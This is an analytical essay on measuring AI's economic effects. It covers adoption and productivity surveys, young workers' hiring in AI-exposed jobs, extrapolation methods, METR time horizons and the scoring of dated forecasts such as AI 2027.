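Company accounts should eventually reflect any gain that survives these stages. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from McKinsey's 2026 survey. Of the respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% say it has improved their productivity. Only 37% of respondents attribute any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That share is about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. About 6% of respondents credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its effect significant.

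Both figures are people's own judgements. Company accounts don't show how much profit is due to AI, so respondents have to estimate what profit would have been without it. The 37% includes effects of any size, so it isn't the share of firms for which AI has paid back its cost.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The survey is especially useful here because the same people answered questions about both the past and the future.

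| | Past three years | Next three years (average expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 89% report no effect | +1.4% |
| Employment | More than 90% report no effect | −0.7% |
| Output | – | +0.8% |

The middle column records observations, but imprecise ones, because an executive may not notice an effect of half a percent. It also gives shares of executives rather than average effects. If 89% of firms had gained nothing and the other 11% had gained 5% each, the average gain would be about 0.55%.

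The right-hand column is an observation only of what executives expect. As a claim about 2028, it is an assumption. It can't be an extrapolation, because the executives report almost no past effect to extrapolate from. The three numbers are consistent with each other, since output growth of 0.8% with 0.7% fewer staff gives about 1.5% more output per person, but the expectations could still be wrong.

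The expected gain of 1.4% over three years is also modest, at less than half a percent a year. American executives expect 2.25% over the same period, or about three-quarters of a percent a year. The researchers also surveyed employees in the United States, who expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Anyone citing the survey as evidence for or against job losses therefore has to say whose expectation they are citing.

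Tinkoff and colleagues provide a rough test of such expectations. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had. The same pattern appeared among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in respondents does not explain it. In the newest survey, 39% expect a reduction. If they overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will report one next year, but one year's error is weak evidence that the proportion will hold. The expected cuts could also still happen, but later than respondents predicted.

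### Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

Total employment figures could hide losses in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in records from the American payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

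They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. The headline result is that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

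About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Employers hired fewer young workers, and hardly any of the gap comes from dismissals. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

Several details point towards AI as a cause. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, not in those where people mostly use it as an assistant. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The researchers suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, and that beginners have mostly textbook knowledge.

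Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work is the cause. OPB also describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Employers might reasonably avoid hiring beginners for such jobs because beginners are harder to train from a distance.

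Remote work and AI exposure are difficult to separate because they affect the same jobs. Only two occupations suited to remote work are in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate them by looking at jobs that people cannot do from home, where young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind. They also adjusted for how common remote work is in each occupation, and the gap hardly changed.

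The result is much less certain when they adjust for several things at once. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18% relative to the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for remote work, interest rates and education together, the estimated fall was about 5%, with a standard error of 7.5 points. The interval around that estimate runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 10%, so it includes both no effect and the full original fall. With these controls, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the effect disappears or which explanation is right.

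Adjusting for education corrects a mistake if graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the sort of knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

Other critics point to unemployment among young people in general. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that graduates' position relative to other workers had been getting worse since early 2021, while only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, although graduates are more likely to work in occupations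 exposed to AI. These findings are good evidence that something other than AI has hurt young workers, but they do not rule out additional losses from AI in exposed occupations during a general slump. To test for those losses, a researcher has to compare young workers in more and less exposed jobs during the slump.

A fair reading is that the gap in these payroll records is real and comes mostly from employers' hiring, but that AI's share of the cause is unknown. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would help, but only if the comparison accounts for the possibility that growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI.

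### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

News reports often rely on employers' own statements that AI led them to cut jobs, but the stated reason may not be the real one. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Another company that has replaced staff with AI may call the cuts a "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity. Counts of announced layoffs by stated reason include both kinds of error. An announcement may also come months before any job ends, or cover jobs that the company later keeps.

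New York State has tried to create an official record of layoffs that employers attribute to technology. Large employers there must notify the state before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the notice form has asked whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. The form asks employers who answer yes to name the technology, such as AI or robots. No employer answered yes in the first few months.

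This is weak evidence that AI had caused no layoffs. Employers decide what counts as a reason, and nobody checks their answers against what happened to the work. A manager who cut a team because of costs, and was able to because AI now did some of its tasks, could honestly leave the box empty. The notice rules also don't cover small layoffs. A ticked box would only show that an employer had blamed automation, which includes technology much older than chatbots.

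The larger problem with layoff notices is that they don't record reduced hiring. If a firm used to recruit 20 graduates a year and now recruits 12, it hires eight fewer people a year without reporting any layoffs. The ADP data show this kind of change. Job openings and hires by age and occupation are therefore a better place to look for an early effect of AI than layoff notices, even when employers fill in the forms carefully.

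To check whether AI caused a particular layoff, a reader would want to know which tasks the workers did, whether an AI system was doing those tasks before or soon after they left, and whether the firm hired other people or contractors for the same work. If the firm's sales had fallen by a fifth and competitors without AI had made similar cuts, AI would be a poor explanation, even if the firm had cited it in a press release.

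### The productivity J-curve

Some economists expect a major new technology to produce weak results at this stage. To benefit from it, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and prepare their data. This work takes paid time, but statisticians mostly do not count the result as output or investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are doing the work and too high later, when it pays off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021.

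Take an invented firm with 100 employees who each produce one unit a day.

| Year | What the staff do | Units a day | Measured productivity against the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 100 produce | 100 | – |
| 1 | 94 produce, 6 redesign the work | 94 | −6% |
| 2 | 94 produce 5% more each, 6 continue the redesign | 98.7 | −1.3% |
| 3 | All 100 produce 10% more each | 110 | +10% |

The firm is no less efficient in year 1 than before, because six people are making something useful that the statistics leave out. The measured gain in year 3 overstates the real gain, because it depends on two years of unrecorded work by those six people.

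The argument explains why low measured productivity does not prove that AI is useless. But it can also be used to excuse a technology that never raises productivity, because its early results would look the same as those of one that eventually does. Anyone who uses the argument to dismiss weak results should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

One check is whether firms are putting enough effort into adopting AI to hide a productivity gain. If a firm has become 6% more productive but its measured productivity is flat, about 6% of its effort must be going into work that the statistics miss. That work would show up inside the firm as training days, project teams and consultants' bills. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the largest profit gains have fundamentally redesigned some of their work because of AI, but only a quarter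 of the others have. For many of those other organisations, light use explains the missing gain more simply than hidden investment does.

Another check is to follow firms that adopted AI early. If the J-curve theory is right, they should pull ahead of similar firms once they have finished reorganising. If they still have no advantage several years later, and have stopped spending on reorganisation, the theory has failed for those firms. It would also fail for an economy in which AI-related reorganisation had slowed down and productivity had not picked up. These checks need a deadline. Past technologies took years to show up in productivity statistics, but if supporters extend the wait each time the gains fail to appear, the theory can't be tested.

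A rise in productivity would support the J-curve only if it came after the building, and mainly in the firms that did it.

### The indicators that Federal Reserve staff follow

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July 2026 note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen list public statistics that could show AI use changing output or jobs as it happens. They list the statistics in the order they expect a new technology to affect them.

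| Group | Indicators | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and cost | METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate); the cost of computing chips; Korean export prices for memory chips | A system that can do a task may still be expensive to connect to a firm's own software |
| Investment and adoption | Technology companies' capital spending; data-centre construction; purchases of computers; chip production; AI-related contributions to GDP growth; the Census Bureau's adoption rate by firm size | Spending includes equipment for other purposes, and adoption rates don't show depth of use |
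| Productivity and labour | Productivity in sectors with high, medium and low exposure; unemployment and participation by age; layoffs and job openings, overall and in the information sector | Exposed sectors may have grown faster for reasons that predate AI |

The order helps prevent a common mistake with the middle group, which is to treat AI spending's contribution to GDP as proof that AI is making workers more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. AI-related spending contributed noticeably to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports of computer equipment offset much of it in some quarters.

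When looking for an AI effect on productivity, the size of the gap in growth between sectors matters less than whether it has changed. Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year in highly exposed sectors and 0.5% in the least exposed. If the figures were the same before 2022, the 1.5-point gap is no evidence of an AI effect. If the gap widened to 2.5 points after firms adopted AI, that would be some evidence, and stronger if the extra growth came from the firms that used AI most. Soto and colleagues find that more exposed sectors appear to have faster productivity growth, but that the trends have been fairly steady over time.

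The staff conclude that the American economy was still in a building phase in mid-2026, without broad job losses. Three developments would suggest that it was leaving that phase: a lasting change in jobs for AI-exposed groups, productivity gains that accompany the investment, or a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed sectors. The gap in young workers' hiring may be an early case of the first, but the note's public figures can't confirm it because they give young people's unemployment by age, not by occupation. The unemployment rate also excludes people who stop looking for work, so the staff track labor force participation as well. Neither measure would show a loss if a graduate couldn't find a software job and took one in a café.

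## Testing an extrapolation from present use

The indicators that Federal Reserve staff follow stop at the latest release, but most policy arguments depend on a figure for a later year. Extending the trend is the usual way to get one. Four checks, in this order, show how far the data support the result.

1. **Quantity.** Write down what someone measured and what the conclusion is about. If they differ, the conclusion rests on an assumption.
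2. **Period.** Find the first and last dates, the number of readings between them, and any change in how the figures were collected. A trend measured over ten months is weak support for a claim about the next ten years.
3. **Curve.** Ask whether the author extended a straight line, a constant percentage growth rate or something that levels off, and why.
4. **Constants.** List what has to carry on as before for the trend to continue.

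Authors skip the fourth check most often, because the constants rarely appear on the chart. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Five more years at that pace would increase it about 1,000- to 7,800-fold. Someone who extends a capability trend to 2031 is assuming that developers will find and pay for that much computing power, or that better methods will make up for any shortfall.

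### Three dates from one survey

Suppose that in August 2026 a writer wants to estimate when half of American firms will be using AI if adoption continues at its present rate. The Census Bureau's survey provides two figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 18% for the period that began in November 2025, and the reading for the end of July 2026 rounds to 22%. The writer dates the first figure to the end of November, so the two are eight months apart.

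The first share is p₀, the second is p₁, and t is the number of months between them. The number of further months until adoption reaches 50% is n.

- **Straight line.** The same number of firms start using AI every month.
  n = t × (50 − p₁) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) = 8 × 28 ÷ 4 = 56 months, or March 2031.
- **Constant percentage growth.** The number of users grows by the same percentage every month.
  n = t × ln(50 ÷ p₁) ÷ ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) = 8 × 0.821 ÷ 0.201 = 32.7 months, or April 2029.
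- **Logistic curve.** Growth depends both on how many firms already use AI and on how many are left to start, which gives an S shape. With L(p) = ln(p ÷ (100 − p)), which is zero at 50%,
  n = t × −L(p₁) ÷ (L(p₁) − L(p₀)) = 8 × 1.266 ÷ 0.251 = 40.4 months, or December 2029.

Fitting different curves to the same two numbers therefore gives dates almost two years apart. The dates also change when the writer replaces the rounded figures with the actual readings, which Kent Applied lists, and again when the writer uses the newest reading on the same question.

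| Readings | Straight line | Constant growth | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (end of November 2025) to 22% (end of July 2026) | March 2031 | April 2029 | December 2029 |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) to 21.8% (26 July 2026) | November 2030 | January 2029 | August 2029 |
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) to 24.6% (4 October 2026) | October 2029 | July 2028 | December 2028 |

Ten more weeks of data moved the straight-line date 13 months earlier. The latest figure, 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, would make each date in the bottom row five or six weeks later, but the Bureau had by then changed the term for AI in its question, so the figure doesn't belong on the same line as the earlier ones.

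Two points can't show which curve is right, because each curve passes exactly through both. The readings in between can help test the curves. All three curves in the bottom row put adoption on 3 May 2026 at about 21%, but the actual figure was 19.5%. Adoption rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks before that date and by 5.1 percentage points in the 22 weeks after it. Growth sped up more than any of the curves allows, and the series doesn't show whether the faster pace will last.

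The projected date also depends on the starting point. A straight line from the late January 2026 reading (18.9%) through the early October one reaches 50% at the end of October 2029. Starting two weeks later, when the reading happened to be 17.5%, gives February 2029 instead.

The logistic curve above assumes a ceiling of 100%, meaning that every firm will eventually use AI. If adoption levels off at 60% instead, the curve through the same two points reaches 50% in December 2029, a year later. If it levels off at 45%, adoption never reaches 50%. A constant-growth projection has no ceiling, and the version in the bottom row passes 100% in April 2030, so it must fail before then.

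Using a growth rate from another series is worse than any of these choices. Allen reports that adoption on the Bureau's older, narrower question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Applying that rate to the new question's 17.3% gives 50% in December 2027. Besides extrapolating, this calculation assumes that the uses the old question left out grow as fast as those it covered.

Firms' own expectations are a better guide to the next six months than any curve, and the Bureau asks firms whether they expect to be using AI by then. At the start of 2025, around 9% expected to be, and Allen finds that adoption by the end of June was in line with that. In the survey period from November 2025 to January 2026, firms' answers implied 22% adoption, and the measured figure for late July was 21.8%. These expectations have therefore been accurate over at least a short record, but they cover only the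 next six months, not the years to 2029.

A fair version of the writer's sentence would be, "If adoption continues to grow at roughly its recent pace, half of American firms may report using AI between mid-2028 and early 2031." Even that range covers only the curves in the table.

### From a capability trend to a claim about use

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted trend in AI. METR times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

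A horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person five hours. It doesn't mean the model works for five hours, or that it can do whatever an employee does in an afternoon. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours, but two months later Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour.

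From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster pace, a doubling every four months. Growing from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in September 2027 at the slower pace and in December 2026 at the faster one. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

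METR has since added much longer tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on this kind of work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can check whether code runs, which makes coding easier to train for and test than choosing a research direction. A trend in tasks that software can check is therefore weak evidence about progress on other tasks.

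Even within software, a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes turned out to be nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may overstate how fast models were improving at the time.

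The pace of improvement can also change. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

These problems all concern the trend as a measure of capability. The first check, on quantity, raises a separate problem, which this invented argument illustrates: "The length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, so by 2028 most firms will have handed whole projects to AI." The first half is about test results, but the second half is about what firms do. The step between them is an assumption, because task length doesn't measure prices, contracts, access to company files, or how many failures an employer will tolerate.

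The four-month doubling rate transfers badly to firm adoption. Between 16 November 2025 and 4 October 2026, a quantity that doubled every four months would have grown about sixfold. Firm adoption started at 17.3% and grew by a factor of 1.42. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached 108%, which is impossible.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* tests the link between capability and use more directly. The company grouped the tasks in its GDPval test by department, such as engineering or marketing, and calculated how much better GPT-5.6 did on each group than GPT-5.5. It then compared those gains with the growth in each department's share of requests sent to OpenAI's most capable models. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34. On a simple reading, differences in test gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34 squared). With only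 19 departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be zero. The data cover only people who already use OpenAI's products at work, so they can't show whether a better model brings in new firms.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data on OpenAI's and Google's internal AI use show much shorter horizons on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At an 80% success rate, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. Internal data are closer to deployment than any test is. But four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he makes a stronger case against equating test horizons with horizons on real work than for forecasting slow growth.

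### Revenue, investment and data centres

Many writers cite AI companies' revenue or spending as proof that AI has spread, because money is easier to count than use. Revenue is better evidence than spending because it shows that customers found the product worth paying for at least once. It also gives more weight to heavy users than an adoption survey does, but it does not show how many customers there are or what they got for their money.

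American payment data show that revenue can be a misleading measure of how widely AI is used. In Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Firms in that top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. If the top 1% doubled their spending and other firms' spending stayed the same, the two companies' revenue from these customers would rise by 80% without a single new user. Some of the biggest spenders may also build AI into products they sell to others, in which case one large bill covers thousands of users who don't appear in the payment data.

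Revenue can also rise more slowly than use. Ramp reports that the average price of a million tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, fell by 21% in a month. If spending on tokens rises by 2% while the price falls by 21%, the number of tokens bought grows by about 29% (1.02 ÷ 0.79). So estimating growth in use from revenue also requires price data.

Spending by department gives some idea of how deep AI use goes. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October 2026. The share from a second kind of work, customer service, had grown quickly from a very small base of 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

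Investment reflects what the investor expects. A company orders chips and buildings to meet the demand it expects when they are ready, possibly years later. Sarma and colleagues describe the spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, more than $300 billion a year under their 2025 plans, as an implicit forecast. They take it seriously because the companies lose money if the forecast is wrong. They also give reasons not to treat it as independent confirmation. The biggest investors often also make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their predictions seem to support each other. A firm may also invest without believing that transformative AI is near, because it doesn't want to risk a rival developing it first.

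The Centre for Future Generations relies partly on investment when it argues that transformative effects could come within years. It points to technical progress, sustained spending by companies that are usually cautious, and experts' shortened timelines. The case is weaker because these three kinds of evidence are not independent. Companies spend more because the technology has improved, and some of the people with the shortest timelines run the companies. Spending was also far ahead of sales in the think tank's own figures. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024, a year in which Microsoft's AI revenue was approaching $10 billion.

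A data centre provides firmer evidence as it moves from announcement to operation. An announcement shows what a company hopes to build, a signed power contract shows that it has made a commitment, and a building that draws electricity shows that capacity exists. That capacity may be training the next model rather than serving customers, so a writer making a claim about deployment needs to know how much of it is answering customers' requests, which companies seldom publish.

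Investment could also pay off without broad adoption. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment. If so, the investors' forecast could come true even with most firms still spending about $16 per employee a month.

### How fast could use spread?

Many disagreements about extrapolation stem from a dispute over the fourth check. One side expects organisations to keep changing at roughly the speed they always have, and the other thinks that AI itself will make them change faster.

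Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations, laws and habits limit how fast AI changes the economy. Even with a better model, people still have to rewrite a hospital's procedures and decide who is liable for a mistake. Electricity is the usual precedent. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found a lag of two to four decades between the first use of electric power in American factories and productivity gains across the sector. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to factory design. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the floor, which often meant waiting for a new building.

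Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the other side in *Situational Awareness* (2024). As Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument, sufficiently capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. A firm does not redesign its offices for a capable new employee, who reads the files, asks colleagues and works with the existing systems. An AI system that could do the same would require far less preparation than an electric motor did. Firms would also feel pressure to adopt AI because they could lose business to competitors that did.

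The argument is stronger for some barriers than for others. AI could plausibly connect old databases, write procedures and train staff. It can't grant itself a medical licence or change the law on liability, and doing the paperwork faster doesn't remove a regulator's waiting period. Physical work needs machines that someone has to build. But new firms are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because they have no old procedures to change. If companies built around AI take customers from established ones, an industry can change faster than any of its established companies.

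Generative AI has had a faster start than older technologies. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer. But even when a model is available almost everywhere at once, its use spreads at very different speeds. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

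These figures count users, and the electricity figures count productivity, so "100 million users in two months" and "two to four decades" don't contradict each other. A fair comparison would use the date of first use for both technologies. The same difficulty affects a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that adoption in that group rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. Only 18% of the businesses using AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations. Supporters of slow diffusion can cite the 18%, but they would also need earlier figures to show how fast integration is happening. If the share was 5% a year earlier, integration is moving quickly.

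OpenAI's usage data slightly support the faster forecasts. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, requests to its most capable models grew 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. Once a firm has AI in place, its staff can switch to a better model within weeks, without new buildings or procedures. Nothing similar was possible with electric motors. Easy switching speeds up later improvements at firms that already use AI, but it doesn't help other firms start.

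Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually settle the dispute, because both sides can explain the present figures. Rapid sign-ups with little economic effect are consistent with a technology that changes the economy slowly and with the early years of one that changes it quickly. Some observations would still be stronger evidence than others.

| Observation | Favours organisational limits if | Favours AI removing the limits if |
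|---|---|---|
| Time from purchase to routine use in firms new to AI | It stays about the same from one generation of models to the next | It falls sharply with each generation |
| Who does the work of installing AI | Consultants and staff still spend as many hours on it | AI agents do most of it |
| Firms with the same access to AI but different rules | Use stays low wherever rules or procedures are strict | Use rises in both, and the gap closes |
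| New firms and established ones | Both reorganise at a similar pace | New firms built around AI take a growing share of sales |

The first row is the most direct test. Suppose hospitals new to AI needed 18 months to bring a 2024 system into routine use. If hospitals new to AI in 2028 still need 16 months, better models have done little to speed up organisational change. If they need four months, Aschenbrenner's side has strong evidence. The comparison has to leave out hospitals installing their second system, since they would be quicker anyway. It also has to allow for better instructions and more experienced suppliers, which speed up the adoption of any technology.

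Aschenbrenner's argument is about systems more capable than today's, so slow adoption now doesn't refute it, but present evidence can't support it either. To make it testable, its supporters would have to name a capability, such as completing month-long projects at an 80% success rate, and say how much faster they expect adoption to become once models have it. Narayanan and Kapoor's side could accept the same test and name the adoption speed that would change their minds.

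## Scoring dated forecasts against what happened

Once a forecast's date has passed, readers can compare it with what happened. This is harder than it sounds, because people tend to remember forecasts in shortened form, and forecasters can often interpret a forecast so that it counts as correct. The following five rules help.

1. **Fix the wording.** Score the original sentence, including words such as "may", and not the headline. *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) is a forecaster's review of his own predictions from that January. He had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. He later decided he was wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed.
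2. **Split capability from deployment.** "AI will read scans better than doctors and replace them" needs two scores.
3. **Name the source that will settle it.** In one survey, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, including whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI then dropped that category, so nobody could score the answers, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*
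4. **Record the dates** of the forecast, the deadline and the data. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%.
5. **Count the claims that are too vague to score.** If a forecaster makes 20 claims, of which six are right, two are wrong and 12 are vague, "75% correct" describes only eight of them.

Forecasts that give a probability need another method, because a 70% forecast isn't refuted when the event fails to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts in the survey were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats,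 and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to show that the group was bad at forecasting, and most claims that a forecaster has a good record also rest on too few questions.

### What AI 2027 predicted about AI in use

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it gives dates for many details. It appeared in April 2025 and describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up AI research until they surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

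The title of AI 2027 makes the forecast look more definite than it was. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for an AI that could do all the coding at an AI company, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2030. These estimates are consistent, because the most likely year can still have a low probability. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen then.

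The AI 2027 scenario was also never likely to come true in every detail. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when each is unlikely. Scoring the details one at a time is therefore fairer.

The table takes the main statements about AI in use and its effects, and labels what supported each one in April 2025.

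| Statement | Basis in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: the world gets its first glimpse of AI agents, which struggle to find widespread use | Partly observation, since OpenAI's agent Operator was already out | Broadly right, though "widespread" has no threshold |
| Mid-2025: the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | Observation, since two products cost $200 and $500 | Still true, but hardly a forecast |
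| Mid-2025: coding agents sometimes save hours or even days | Extrapolation of capability, assumption about use | Plausible, but "sometimes" makes it hard to fail |
| 2025: AI companies' revenue triples | Extrapolation | Too low |
| Early 2026: savvy people automate routine parts of their jobs | Observation, since some already did | Too vague to score |
| Late 2026: AI takes some jobs and creates others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Assumption | Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs fell, but AI's share of the cause is unknown |
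| 2026: the stock market rises 30% | Assumption | Can be scored after the year ends |

*AI 2027* is much more exact about capability and money than about use. For mid-2025, it predicts scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but it predicts only that "many" companies find ways to fit agents into their work. A finding that the scenario was roughly on track is therefore little evidence of how far AI has spread.

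Revenue is the best documented of the statements about the market. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion for the leading company. For 2026, the scenario shows $35 billion in revenue over the whole year, while its authors also cite $55 billion in annualised revenue at the end of the year. The two figures roughly agree, because steady percentage growth from $18 billion to $55 billion would bring in about $33 billion over the year. Scoring either forecast against the wrong measure could make a correct forecast look wrong.

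### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project published its first grades of its AI 2027 scenario in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judges most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

Pace here means how fast events unfold compared with the scenario's timeline. For example, in the scenario the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months. On a simple reading, its valuation reached the predicted figure at a third of the predicted pace.

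The same method converts the overall pace of 0.65 into new dates. The scenario's final phase, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends heavily on how the grades are combined. The group averaged by category, which gave results between 58% and 66%. It reasonably did not want one subject to count for almost half the result, and seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The final run would begin in April 2028 at 58% and in May 2027 at 84%.

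Two of the grades depend on what counts as the original forecast. METR's time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they published, which contained an error. The published graph is the forecast to score because it was the only one readers had. The 1.04 ratio is still useful for judging the underlying model.

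The other is the estimate of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. The forecast's starting value was higher than its authors later thought justified, partly because METR's trial, in which developers took longer with AI, had not come out yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast today and predicts 1.5 times in a year. If the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3, the speedup rose by as much as predicted but only reached the forecast's starting value, so the measured pace of progress is zero. A single score can't show that the forecaster overestimated the starting value but predicted the increase correctly.

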